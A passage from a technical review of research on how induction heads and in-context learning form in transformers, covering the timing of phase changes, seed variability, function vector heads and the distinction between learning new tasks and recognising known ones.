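Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on a fixed collection of ten-state Markov chains. With more than about 94 chains, the models switched abruptly from using single-state statistics to using pair statistics by forming an induction head. With fewer, they learned to use a different circuit to recognise the training chains, and their use of pair statistics developed gradually. The abruptness therefore comes from a particular mechanism,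 not from learning from context in general.

To explain the abrupt case, Gibson and colleagues derived a simplified transformer with eight parameters plus its position settings. Two quantities dominate its training: the strength of attention to the previous state and the strength of matching. Two weak statistical effects increase both from the start. A chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous position helps a little even without an induction head. And if state B often follows state A, an average over the positions up to B contains slightly more of A, so matching also helps a little. Both strengths therefore grow slowly, even without a random fluctuation, until the softmax makes the loss fall steeply.

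Gibson and colleagues tested this by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence at random, which removes the direct reward for attending to the previous position. As the theory predicts, attention to that position then grew with the square of training time rather than linearly.

Their theory gives a waiting time proportional to N/log N for sequences of length N, when the loss counts only the final prediction. Doubling the sequence length from 256 to 512 states increases the wait by a factor of about 1.8, compared with four in Muşat and colleagues' model. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Only one pair in a list of N is relevant, whereas ten states recur many times in a long sequence and provide many matches. Experiments with more standard transformers agreed with the theory under plain gradient descent and simple position settings, but more sophisticated optimisers and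 position encodings added effects it does not capture. Neither formula should be applied directly to a language model.

The softmax may by itself cause some of the abruptness. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied only the previous-token part of the circuit, in a one-layer network trained to copy the preceding token. They calculated which attention pattern the data favour as the number of training examples grows. With softmax attention, the favoured pattern jumps at about 300 examples and the loss drops sharply. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the loss falls early, levels off and then declines gradually as the copying pattern forms. Training with a standard optimiser confirmed both predictions. The theory varies the amount of data, not the training time, so it does not directly describe a training curve. Lavie and colleagues also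 note that a formula for how long a mechanism takes to form cannot show whether the change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because a smooth change could follow the same formula.

### Several drops in one run

If a task needs several mechanisms, the loss can fall in several steps. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) showed that this can happen even in a transformer with a single attention layer. In the task, the next token depended on the previous 12, divided into three groups of decreasing importance. All three heads first attended to the most important group. One head later moved to the next group, and eventually each head attended to a different one.

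The dependent parts here are where a head attends and what it does with the information it finds there. For a simplified regression version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues proved that heads that start out identical all converge on the most important group, and that a head that has begun to break away can settle on the next one. In experiments, a simplified architecture whose heads started exactly equal never got past the first group. When the groups were equally important, an ordinary one-block transformer learned one group and then the other two together. Three mechanisms produced only two drops, so the number of drops is an unreliable count of the mechanisms that have formed.

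Successive drops can also mark the replacement of one circuit by another. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer transformer a problem that copying cannot solve. Each of three hidden tasks assigned its own labels to 64 kinds of item. The model saw four labelled examples from one task and had to work out which task it was in order to label a different item.

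Accuracy rose in three stages, each with its own attention pattern:

| Accuracy | What the model uses |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | Only the item to be labelled, ignoring the examples |
| About 75% | That item and the examples' labels, but not which label belongs to which item |
| 100% | The examples as complete item–label pairs |

Labels can help even without their items because they can rule out a wrong answer. Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a simpler case of two tasks, where no two items share a label within each task. The new item then has two candidate labels, one from each task. If one candidate already belongs to an example, it must be wrong, so the other is correct. With eight kinds of item, this determines the answer in four out of seven cases, and guessing in the rest gives an overall accuracy of about 79%. Measured accuracies were close to the predicted ones for different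 numbers of items.

The final circuit still groups each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, but it uses the pairs to identify a task instead of copying an answer. All three tasks appeared in training, so even 100% accuracy is evidence of identifying a known task rather than learning a new one. With more heads, the steps in the accuracy curve became less distinct, but attention inside the model still changed abruptly.

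### From small models to language models

None of these proofs covers an ordinary language model, which has many layers and MLPs and is trained on varied text with an adaptive optimiser. Observations of language models are consistent with the explanation, though. Barez and colleagues describe early checkpoints that predict from token frequencies and gain nothing from an earlier occurrence of the same pair, much like models in the single-token stage on Markov chains. The smeared-key experiments of Olsson and colleagues also fit. They supplied the previous token directly, which removes one of the dependent parts, and the change came earlier. But nobody has clamped the parts of an induction circuit one by one while training a large language model.

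The loss curve of a small model trained on a single task shows a long plateau, while a language model's loss keeps falling because the model is also learning thousands of other things. A sudden gain from one mechanism therefore appears as a bump in that steady decline.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides evidence against the explanation that the change is abrupt because the model is trained on especially useful text at that moment. The training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly throughout training, although the heads' scores jumped within a short window. The heads were emerging during steps 1,400 to 1,500, and influential samples from well before or after those steps also helped them develop when used in that window, more than random samples did. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in that window.

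## Can the time of the change be predicted, and does it come in every run?

If no special text triggers the change, its timing may depend on general settings that developers choose before training. Aoyama and colleagues found a formula that uses two such settings to predict when induction heads begin to form. Individual abilities that rely on copying from the input are much harder to predict, and in some training runs the model never acquires them.

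### A formula with two settings

Each update of the weights uses a batch of text sequences. The batch size B is the number of sequences in the batch, and the context length C is the number of tokens in each sequence. According to the formula, induction heads begin to form after N training tokens, where

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Each update uses B × C tokens, so the number of updates is

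U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. They trained 29 themselves, none larger than 350 million parameters. The other six came from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head throughout training and approximated the curve with three straight segments: a flat start, a climb and a plateau. The formula predicts when the climb starts.

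Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates how much the formula explains, because both counts are calculated using B and C. The number of tokens per update (B times C) ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so even a rule that every model changes at the same update would produce a high correlation. A stricter test fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), which is still a good result for a formula based on two settings.

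Model size did not improve the prediction. Its estimated effect was very close to zero, and the 95% confidence interval is consistent with a model ten times larger changing anywhere from about a quarter earlier to a third later. Above 350 million parameters, the only evidence comes from the Pythia models, whose early checkpoints are too far apart to reveal moderate differences.

### The prediction for Pythia

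Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, confirm that Pythia models were trained on batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. For these settings the formula gives

N = 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 820 million tokens.

Each training step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the climb should start at about step 391. Pythia's checkpoints are at powers of two up to step 512, then at every thousandth step. The predicted start therefore falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512.

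The figure of 391 is less precise than it looks. The formula gives 409 with unrounded coefficients, and about 330 with coefficients that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to a smaller set of repeated runs. All three figures fall between the same two checkpoints. This is also not an independent test of the formula, because Pythia models were among those used to fit it.

The prediction is well below the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported for their models, partly because they dated the change by the steepest part of the rise in the ICL score, whereas the formula predicts when a head's attention score starts to rise. The heads studied in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also emerged later, at roughly 3 billion tokens in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, fewer than any model used for the formula. A developer can therefore treat the prediction as the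 earliest point at which to look for the change, and expect the change to continue for some time afterwards.

The formula can be checked against models that were not used to fit it. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained models with 127 million parameters and a different architecture on batches of eight sequences of 2,048 tokens. Induction heads formed between about 15 and 30 million words, or roughly 21 to 42 million tokens. The formula gives 39 million tokens, near the top of that range.

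### Why a larger batch means fewer updates but more tokens

Doubling the batch size multiplies the predicted number of updates by 2^−0.37, or 0.77, and the number of tokens by 2^0.63, or 1.55. The model would need the same number of updates if only updates mattered, and half as many if only tokens mattered. The prediction falls between these extremes, probably because a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient, which makes each update more useful but not twice as useful.

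Doubling the context length reduces the predicted number of updates before the change by 35% but increases the number of tokens by 30%. Longer sequences also contain more repeated phrases, so an induction head would help more often in each update.

For each combination of settings, the table compares the formula with the average of the runs that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights.

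| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Measured updates | Measured tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

For each combination, the standard deviation across seeds was about 2% to 16% of the number of updates. The formula's errors were larger, up to about 60% for the longest context.

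The measurements also suggest that larger batches and longer contexts help less as they grow. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should have reduced the number of updates by 40%, but reduced it by 16%. Raising the context length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have reduced it by 35%, but reduced it by 11%. Once the gradient estimate is accurate enough, adding more text to each update helps little.

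### When the formula may fail

Longer contexts may eventually delay the change, as they do in the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right earlier token harder to find in natural text too, but that at moderate lengths the extra tokens and repetitions outweigh this difficulty. They saw a possible reversal at their longest contexts but could not confirm its cause. The formula may therefore apply only while the benefits outweigh the difficulty, and many current models train on contexts far longer than the 2,048 tokens it covers.

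The formula also has no term for the learning rate, because Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak rate for every model they trained. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, found that a higher learning rate made copying appear earlier. In their test, which was harder than the usual one, the input contained 50 random sequences and the model had to continue one of them from its first 12 tokens. When they halved or doubled the batch size, the model still reached basic success on this test after about 38,000 updates, so a larger batch used more tokens without reducing the number of updates.

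The timing also depends on the starting weights. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model on one set of English text, then replaced everything tied to its vocabulary and trained it again on other text. Induction heads appeared much earlier than in a model that started with random weights, because the matching and copying circuit had survived in the layers that were kept. A developer who continues training an existing model therefore cannot use the formula for models trained from scratch.

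### How repetitive the data must be

An induction head is useful only if tokens recur and the same token tends to follow them again. Aoyama and colleagues measure these conditions separately, as frequency (the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence) and reliability (the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before).

If each word is one token, the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran" has nine tokens. Three are repeats (the second and third "the" and the second "cat"), so the frequency is 0.33. Of these, only the third "the" is followed by a word that has followed it before, so the reliability is also 0.33.

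To find out how much repetition is enough, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text. They generated it from the word-pair statistics of real English, with a chosen frequency and reliability in the second half of each 64-token sequence. The boundary between success and failure approximately followed

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
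|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

The fitted curve predicts a prefix-matching score of 0.5 for the best head at the boundary, so weaker heads can form slightly below the boundary. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not with a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, even though the text contained the same number of repeated pairs. At a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies what came next last time is of little use because its prediction is wrong nine times out of ten.

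These thresholds do not apply directly to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiments, 46% of tokens in a 1,024-token sequence are repeats, and only 14% of those are followed by the same token as before. The boundary would require about 21%, yet induction heads formed readily. One likely reason is that the artificial text gave every token the same chance of repeating reliably. In real text, a surname may reliably predict the next token while "the" does not, and the average does not show this difference. The Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained, is far more repetitive, with figures of 67% and 54% by the same measurement.

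Real text can still contain too little repetition for induction heads to form. Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them, and more than 95% of those sequences contained no repeated pair. When Aoyama and colleagues kept the sequence length fixed and selected text with more repetition, the score rose more steeply and reached a higher level, but did not start rising at a clearly different time.

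*Mechanistic Data Attribution* shows that particular training texts can change how quickly induction heads form in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing samples chosen for their influence on the heads, up to 10% of the training samples, delayed the heads, while duplicating such samples made them form sooner. Random removals and duplications had hardly any effect. The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included many examples of the markup formats LaTeX and XML. Both groups of models eventually reached similar scores, so the selected data changed how quickly the heads formed but had little effect on their final strength.

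### Ten runs of the same model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report very different results in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Van der Wal and colleagues had trained nine of the ten runs at each size to find out how much chance affects training. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches, so differences between runs could come from either or both.

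Baherwani and colleagues tested each ability with a single prompt. In the copying task, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. They counted the ability as present when the correct token was the model's most probable next token, then searched the checkpoints for the first success.

Even models of the same size first succeeded at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size succeeded. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. A harder task required a model to read a sentence about John and Mary and work out which of them received something. At around 124 million parameters, most seeds often failed to learn this.

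In each successful run, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues gave both checkpoints the same prompt and copied attention patterns from the later one into the earlier one. This changes where a head attends but leaves the earlier model's weights unchanged. They first copied the pattern of one head at a time and picked the 16 heads that raised the probability of the correct answer most. Copying the patterns of several heads together then recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, two of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the token to be copied, as in an induction circuit.

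The earlier checkpoint could therefore use the information once the heads attended to the right places. This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, although choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt makes a positive result more likely. The result also shows that a model can fail a test and still have most of what the ability requires.

### Do the results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues took the best score of any head on random repeated sequences, which rises as soon as a single head starts to attend to the right position. Baherwani and colleagues required the whole model to rank one particular token first after one particular prompt. An induction head may raise the probability of the correct token while other parts of the model still keep a different token ranked first.

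One model that Aoyama and colleagues trained with a batch size of 512 seemed not to have learned the task, judging by its accuracy on repeated random sequences. But the correct token's average rank among all possible tokens had improved abruptly, as it had in the other models.

But the need for a top answer cannot explain all of the scatter. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for when accuracy on repeated random sequences starts to rise. For Pythia's settings, it gives about update 450, only slightly later than for the attention score. The prompt must therefore matter too. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model succeeded at different times on different prompts for the same copying task. Even at 410 million parameters, only seven of the ten models solved every copying prompt in one set of tests. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy before it learns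 to recognise every situation that calls for copying.

The results on their simplest task agree with the formula. The input contained a word split into two tokens, "atten" and "tion", and the model had to complete the word when "atten" appeared again. Induction heads do this, and even small models learned it early and abruptly. Longer or more confusing inputs take more training. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, accuracy with 50 competing sequences surged at about 15 billion tokens, while the formula predicts that induction starts at about 0.4 billion for the same settings.

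Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar contrast between averages and single answers on ordinary multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy was much the same across seeds, with two outliers among the 50 runs. But models that differed only in their seed agreed just moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

Seeds also affect where induction heads form. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same randomly initialised layers three times, with different data orders and vocabularies. Induction heads appeared in every run, but the runs had no head positions in common. Someone tracking one chosen head could therefore miss the change, which would show up in the highest score over all heads.

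The effect of model size is still unclear. According to the formula, size has no detectable effect on when induction begins, but Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably. These findings can both be true if the first induction head forms at the same time in all models, but larger models learn sooner to use it in varied situations. Testing this would require measuring the prefix-matching score and the single-prompt answers in the same runs, for all ten seeds, and the necessary checkpoints are already public.

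## Does the induction phase change show that few-shot learning has formed?

A model that has gone through the phase change can repeat a sequence it has never seen before. Olsson and colleagues call this a simple form of few-shot learning, and argue that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. A developer who sees the signals might therefore reason as follows:

1. Induction heads form at the phase change.
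2. The ICL score jumps when they form.
3. The ICL score measures in-context learning.
4. So the model can now learn a task from examples.

The argument fails because it uses "in-context learning" in two senses. The score measures any improvement in prediction from earlier text, but the conclusion is about learning a task from a few examples.

### Do the heads and the score change together?

Later work supports the link between induction heads and the jump in the ICL score. According to *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), Pythia models' scores rose most sharply between 1 and 2 billion training tokens, when induction heads also emerged.

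The set of induction heads keeps changing after this point, though. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters each. Two thirds of the final induction heads already qualified within the first 0.3–2% of training. But many early induction heads later stopped qualifying and others joined, so of all the heads in the early or final set, only about a third were in both. Ablating induction heads in a finished model therefore tests some heads that did not form at the phase change.

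### What the score mostly measures

In the training data of *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same sequence, so an induction head could help to predict them. The score of an ordinary billion-parameter model jumped suddenly during training. There was no sudden jump when the experimenters recalculated the score using only texts in which copying could not correctly predict either the 50th or the 500th token, so the usual jump mostly reflects copying.

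*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports that its models' few-shot performance improved during training while their in-context learning (ICL) score declined.

### Heads that carry a task

Suppose a prompt reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The answer, "Cairo", does not appear in the prompt, so a model cannot find it by copying. It has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals. Function vector heads help it do this by outputting a compact representation of the task. Adding that representation to the model's activations can make it perform the task without useful examples.

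Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. To find function vector heads, they used a procedure that Eric Todd and colleagues had developed:

1. Give the model 100 prompts for one task, each with ten worked examples, and average the head's output over them.
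2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, but replace the head's output with the average from the intact ones.

The function vector score is

p(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − p(correct answer | shuffled prompt),

averaged over prompts and tasks. If replacing one head's output raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.12, for example, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt.

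Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups. In the others, the overlap was 5–15%. Still, in most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than roughly 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score. Ablating induction heads may therefore also remove some function vector heads.

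### Ablating each kind of head

To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ran the ablations twice. The first time, they ablated the top-scoring induction heads or function vector heads, from 1% to 20% of all heads, replacing each head's output with its average. The second time, they spared heads that might perform both functions by leaving the top 2% of function vector heads intact when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function vector heads.

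In the first version, ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy most, but ablating induction heads also reduced it more than ablating random heads. In the second version, ablating induction heads had about as little effect as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap widened with model size. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

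By contrast, in models with more than 345 million parameters, the ICL score depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* confirms both results in three newer models of up to 3 billion parameters and helps explain them. Beyond the first tokens, ablating function vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount across much of the text, while ablating induction heads raised it more at later tokens. Because the score is the difference in loss between two positions, an equal increase at both cancels out. An ablation that adds 0.20 nats to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token leaves the score unchanged, while one that adds 0.05 nats at the 50th and 0.15 at the 500th lowers it by 0.10.

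The comparison of few-shot accuracy somewhat favors function vector heads, because the procedure selects them by their effect on few-shot prompts but selects induction heads by where they attend in random sequences. Function vector heads have this advantage even when the test tasks differ from those used for selection. The ablations are therefore strong evidence that function vector heads matter, but weaker evidence that induction heads do not.

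How much few-shot performance relies on induction heads also depends on the architecture. Two of the three newer models reuse layers, one by duplicating them during training and the other by applying the same layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, though function vector heads still mattered more.

### The evidence for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached a different conclusion from experiments on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In some tasks, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples, where guessing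 would score 50%.

| Task | Intact model | Top 3% of induction heads ablated | Only their induction attention blocked | Random 3% of heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that both perform induction and carry a task, which Crosbie and Shutova removed along with the other induction heads. The attention-blocking results are harder to explain this way. In those experiments, the heads stayed in place but could not attend to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier, and accuracy on the letter tasks fell almost as far as when the heads were removed. But a head that carries a task may need the same attention to gather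 information about the task.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. "Foo" and "Bar" already appear in the examples, so a loose form of copying can produce the answer. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks include French–English translation, where the model usually has to supply a word that is not in the prompt.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) show how copying can support real few-shot learning. They traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences using arbitrary words as labels. At each label, heads in the middle layers store the class of the preceding sentence. Heads in later layers then attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. These later heads are in effect induction heads that match a class instead of a token.

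A high score on the standard induction test, which uses random tokens, does not guarantee that a head helps with a given few-shot task. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three models, ablating the 16 heads chosen by this score increased the model's preference for the correct label by about 1 nat.

### When each kind of head forms

Yin and Steinhardt also measured both scores at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector heads emerged at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. With so few checkpoints, these timings are approximate, but induction heads emerged first in all seven models.

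Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, well before function vector heads were prominent. This timing is the best support for the developer's inference. Accuracy kept rising afterwards, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may produce the initial rise and function vector heads the later improvement.

Individual heads also changed roles. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head went the other way. Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations:

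- Induction heads could be a precursor, a simple mechanism that helps the model learn a more effective one. But some function vector heads never had high induction scores.
- The heads could combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. But ablating function vector heads without high induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy considerably, which this explanation does not predict.

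They favour the precursor explanation but present it as a conjecture. Testing it requires an intervention during training.

### Training with copying suppressed

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* comes close to such a test. When the loss excluded tokens that induction could predict, the phase changes disappeared. By the end of training, the model trained with this loss was 66% less accurate at continuing repeated random sequences than an ordinary model trained on the same text.

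Having fewer training targets did not cause this drop. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5% on the copying test after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with copying suppressed.

They then tested few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of selecting one from the input, with five examples per prompt. Some tasks, such as sentiment classification, have few possible answers, so the correct one may appear in an example anyway. They therefore repeated the tests with examples that never contained the correct answer.

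| Tasks | Ordinary model | Copying suppressed | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Copying suppressed, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

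The linguistic tasks, such as turning a verb into the past tense, give the cleanest comparison because the correct answer almost never appears in the examples. The model with copying suppressed did better on these tasks. Its overall advantage when the correct answer is excluded from the examples is less meaningful, because that condition penalises copying. For example, in a sentiment task with two possible answers, all five examples then show the wrong one.

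In the tests with answers excluded, the two models acquired few-shot abilities at similar points in training. Function vector heads also formed in the model with copying suppressed, and its few-shot performance depended on them. But its ICL score got worse during training, so a developer who tracked only that score would have concluded that the model was getting worse at in-context learning while it was acquiring few-shot abilities.

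So few-shot learning of this kind does not require an abrupt phase change or strong copying. It may still require some induction, because a weak precursor could have remained in the model with copying suppressed. One head in that model reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model.

A stricter version of the experiment also left out tokens that completed a merely similar pair, which removed 52.5% of all tokens from the loss. Copying accuracy ended 89% below the ordinary model's, and average few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with answers excluded. Few-shot learning may depend on copying, or the model may have lost too much other useful training. The main results come from one run per condition, but two further seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

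### What can form after the bump

The phase change is enough to conclude that a model can copy from its input, including sequences it never saw in training, but it does not show which few-shot tasks the model can do or that its learning mechanisms are complete. Olsson and colleagues saw only one bump in their loss curves, and the function vector heads in Pythia strengthened gradually over most of training, so developers should not expect a second bump when these heads form.

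Some abilities follow much later or not at all. Gao and Gao tested checkpoints of two models from OLMo-2, a family of open language models, using 30 prompts at each checkpoint. Both models could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint, which was at 21 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model and 42 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model. When every example had a different label, the models had to choose one by the class of its sentence. The larger model could do this with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens, but the smaller one still could not after 4 trillion. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model performed at chance at all six checkpoints tested, although induction heads form early in Pythia models.

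Researchers have also found further mechanisms that support few-shot learning:

- Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. Models use them to translate words. When the experimenters ablated ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.
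- *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every sum is one too high. The heads that carry the extra "+1" to a new sum are entirely separate from function vector heads.

Developers who want to know whether few-shot learning has formed need to test for it directly, on several kinds of task and at checkpoints long after the bump in the loss curve. Even then, a high score may mean only that the model has recognised a familiar task.

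## How can learning a new task be told apart from recognising a known one?

Only tasks that are new to a model can show whether it learns from examples or uses them to identify a task it already knows. Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text, so most of the evidence comes from small models trained on artificial tasks that researchers can count.

### Four ways to get the right answer

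Suppose each task is a set of handwritten digits altered by two rules that stay fixed within the task. One rule scrambles every image, and the other renames the digits, so that every 3 might have the label "7". The model receives the scrambled images one at a time and has to label each before it is given the correct label. Kirsch and colleagues distinguish four things a trained model might do.

| | Known code, first image | Known code, later images | New code, first image | New code, later images |
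|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation | Right | Right | Guess | Guess |
| Task identification | Guess | Right | Guess | Guess |
| Zero-shot generalisation | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| General-purpose learning | Guess | Right | Guess | Right |

A model that has memorised its tasks recognises the scrambling from a single image and already knows the labels. A model that identifies tasks needs several labelled images to find the matching task among those it has stored. Zero-shot generalisation means getting a new task right without any examples. A model could do this with unfamiliar handwriting and ordinary labels, but not with renamed digits, because nothing in an image reveals which label a new task assigns to it. A general-purpose learner uses the examples to work out a new task.

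Identification and learning differ only in the last column, so improvement on familiar tasks cannot distinguish them. Rapid improvement is, if anything, a sign of identification. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated the speed of improvement for a simpler task, in which every document consists of random draws from one of D topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for K words. A predictor that already has the probabilities for every topic needs roughly log D words to identify the right topic, which is about nine words for 8,192 topics. A predictor that has to estimate a new topic needs at least about K words. When t is well above K, its loss after t words is still about (K − 1)/(2t) nats above the minimum, which is 0.05 nats after 630 words for a vocabulary of 64 words.

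### How many training tasks it takes

Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers on tasks much like these codes. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, replaced every pixel with a random weighted mix of all the pixels, and shuffled the ten labels. Each new mix and shuffle makes a new task, so they could generate as many as they wanted.

They trained separate models on different numbers of tasks and measured how much accuracy rose from the first image in a sequence to the last. Models trained on few tasks memorised them, and their accuracy did not rise. With more tasks, accuracy rose only on codes from training. With more still, it also rose on new codes, including codes made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that the models had never seen. The rise on new codes required at least 8,192 training tasks.

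An ordinary network trained for comparison saw only one image at a time, so it could not learn from examples. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, as expected if it was memorising them. Large enough transformers trained on enough tasks could handle a seemingly unlimited number.

One transformer, trained on about 34 million digit tasks, had to label the 100th image after seeing 99 labelled ones. Guessing would score 10%. The table compares the transformer with a classifier that updated its weights by gradient descent after each of the same examples.

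| Images | Transformer, weights fixed | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, new codes | 74% | 70% |
| Clothing | 62% | 51% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 38% |
| Small colour photographs | 19% | 15% |

Both methods also scored 100% on random images with random labels. This is weaker evidence of learning because each of those tasks had only ten images, which recur many times in a sequence of 100. A model can therefore look up the label that appeared earlier with the same image, much as an induction head would.

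The figure of 8,192 does not hold in every experiment. Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer 32 times for each number of tasks, and nearly every run either clearly memorised or clearly generalised. Some runs generalised at about 6,000 tasks, and all of them did at larger numbers. In other experiments, models still memorised with 16,384 tasks.

Learning also depended on the size of the model's state, which is Kirsch and colleagues' term for everything a model can carry forward from earlier examples to the next prediction. A recurrent network compresses this into a fixed-length list of numbers. A transformer keeps keys and values for every position, so its state grows with the length of the input and the number of layers. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, scored only 25% on new digit codes. Architectures with similar state sizes learned about equally well, even when their parameter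 counts differed greatly, so parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model can learn to learn.

### The plateau within a single run

The three regimes appear only when researchers compare finished models trained on different numbers of tasks. A developer who trains one model cannot see that transition between regimes, but may see a different one during training.

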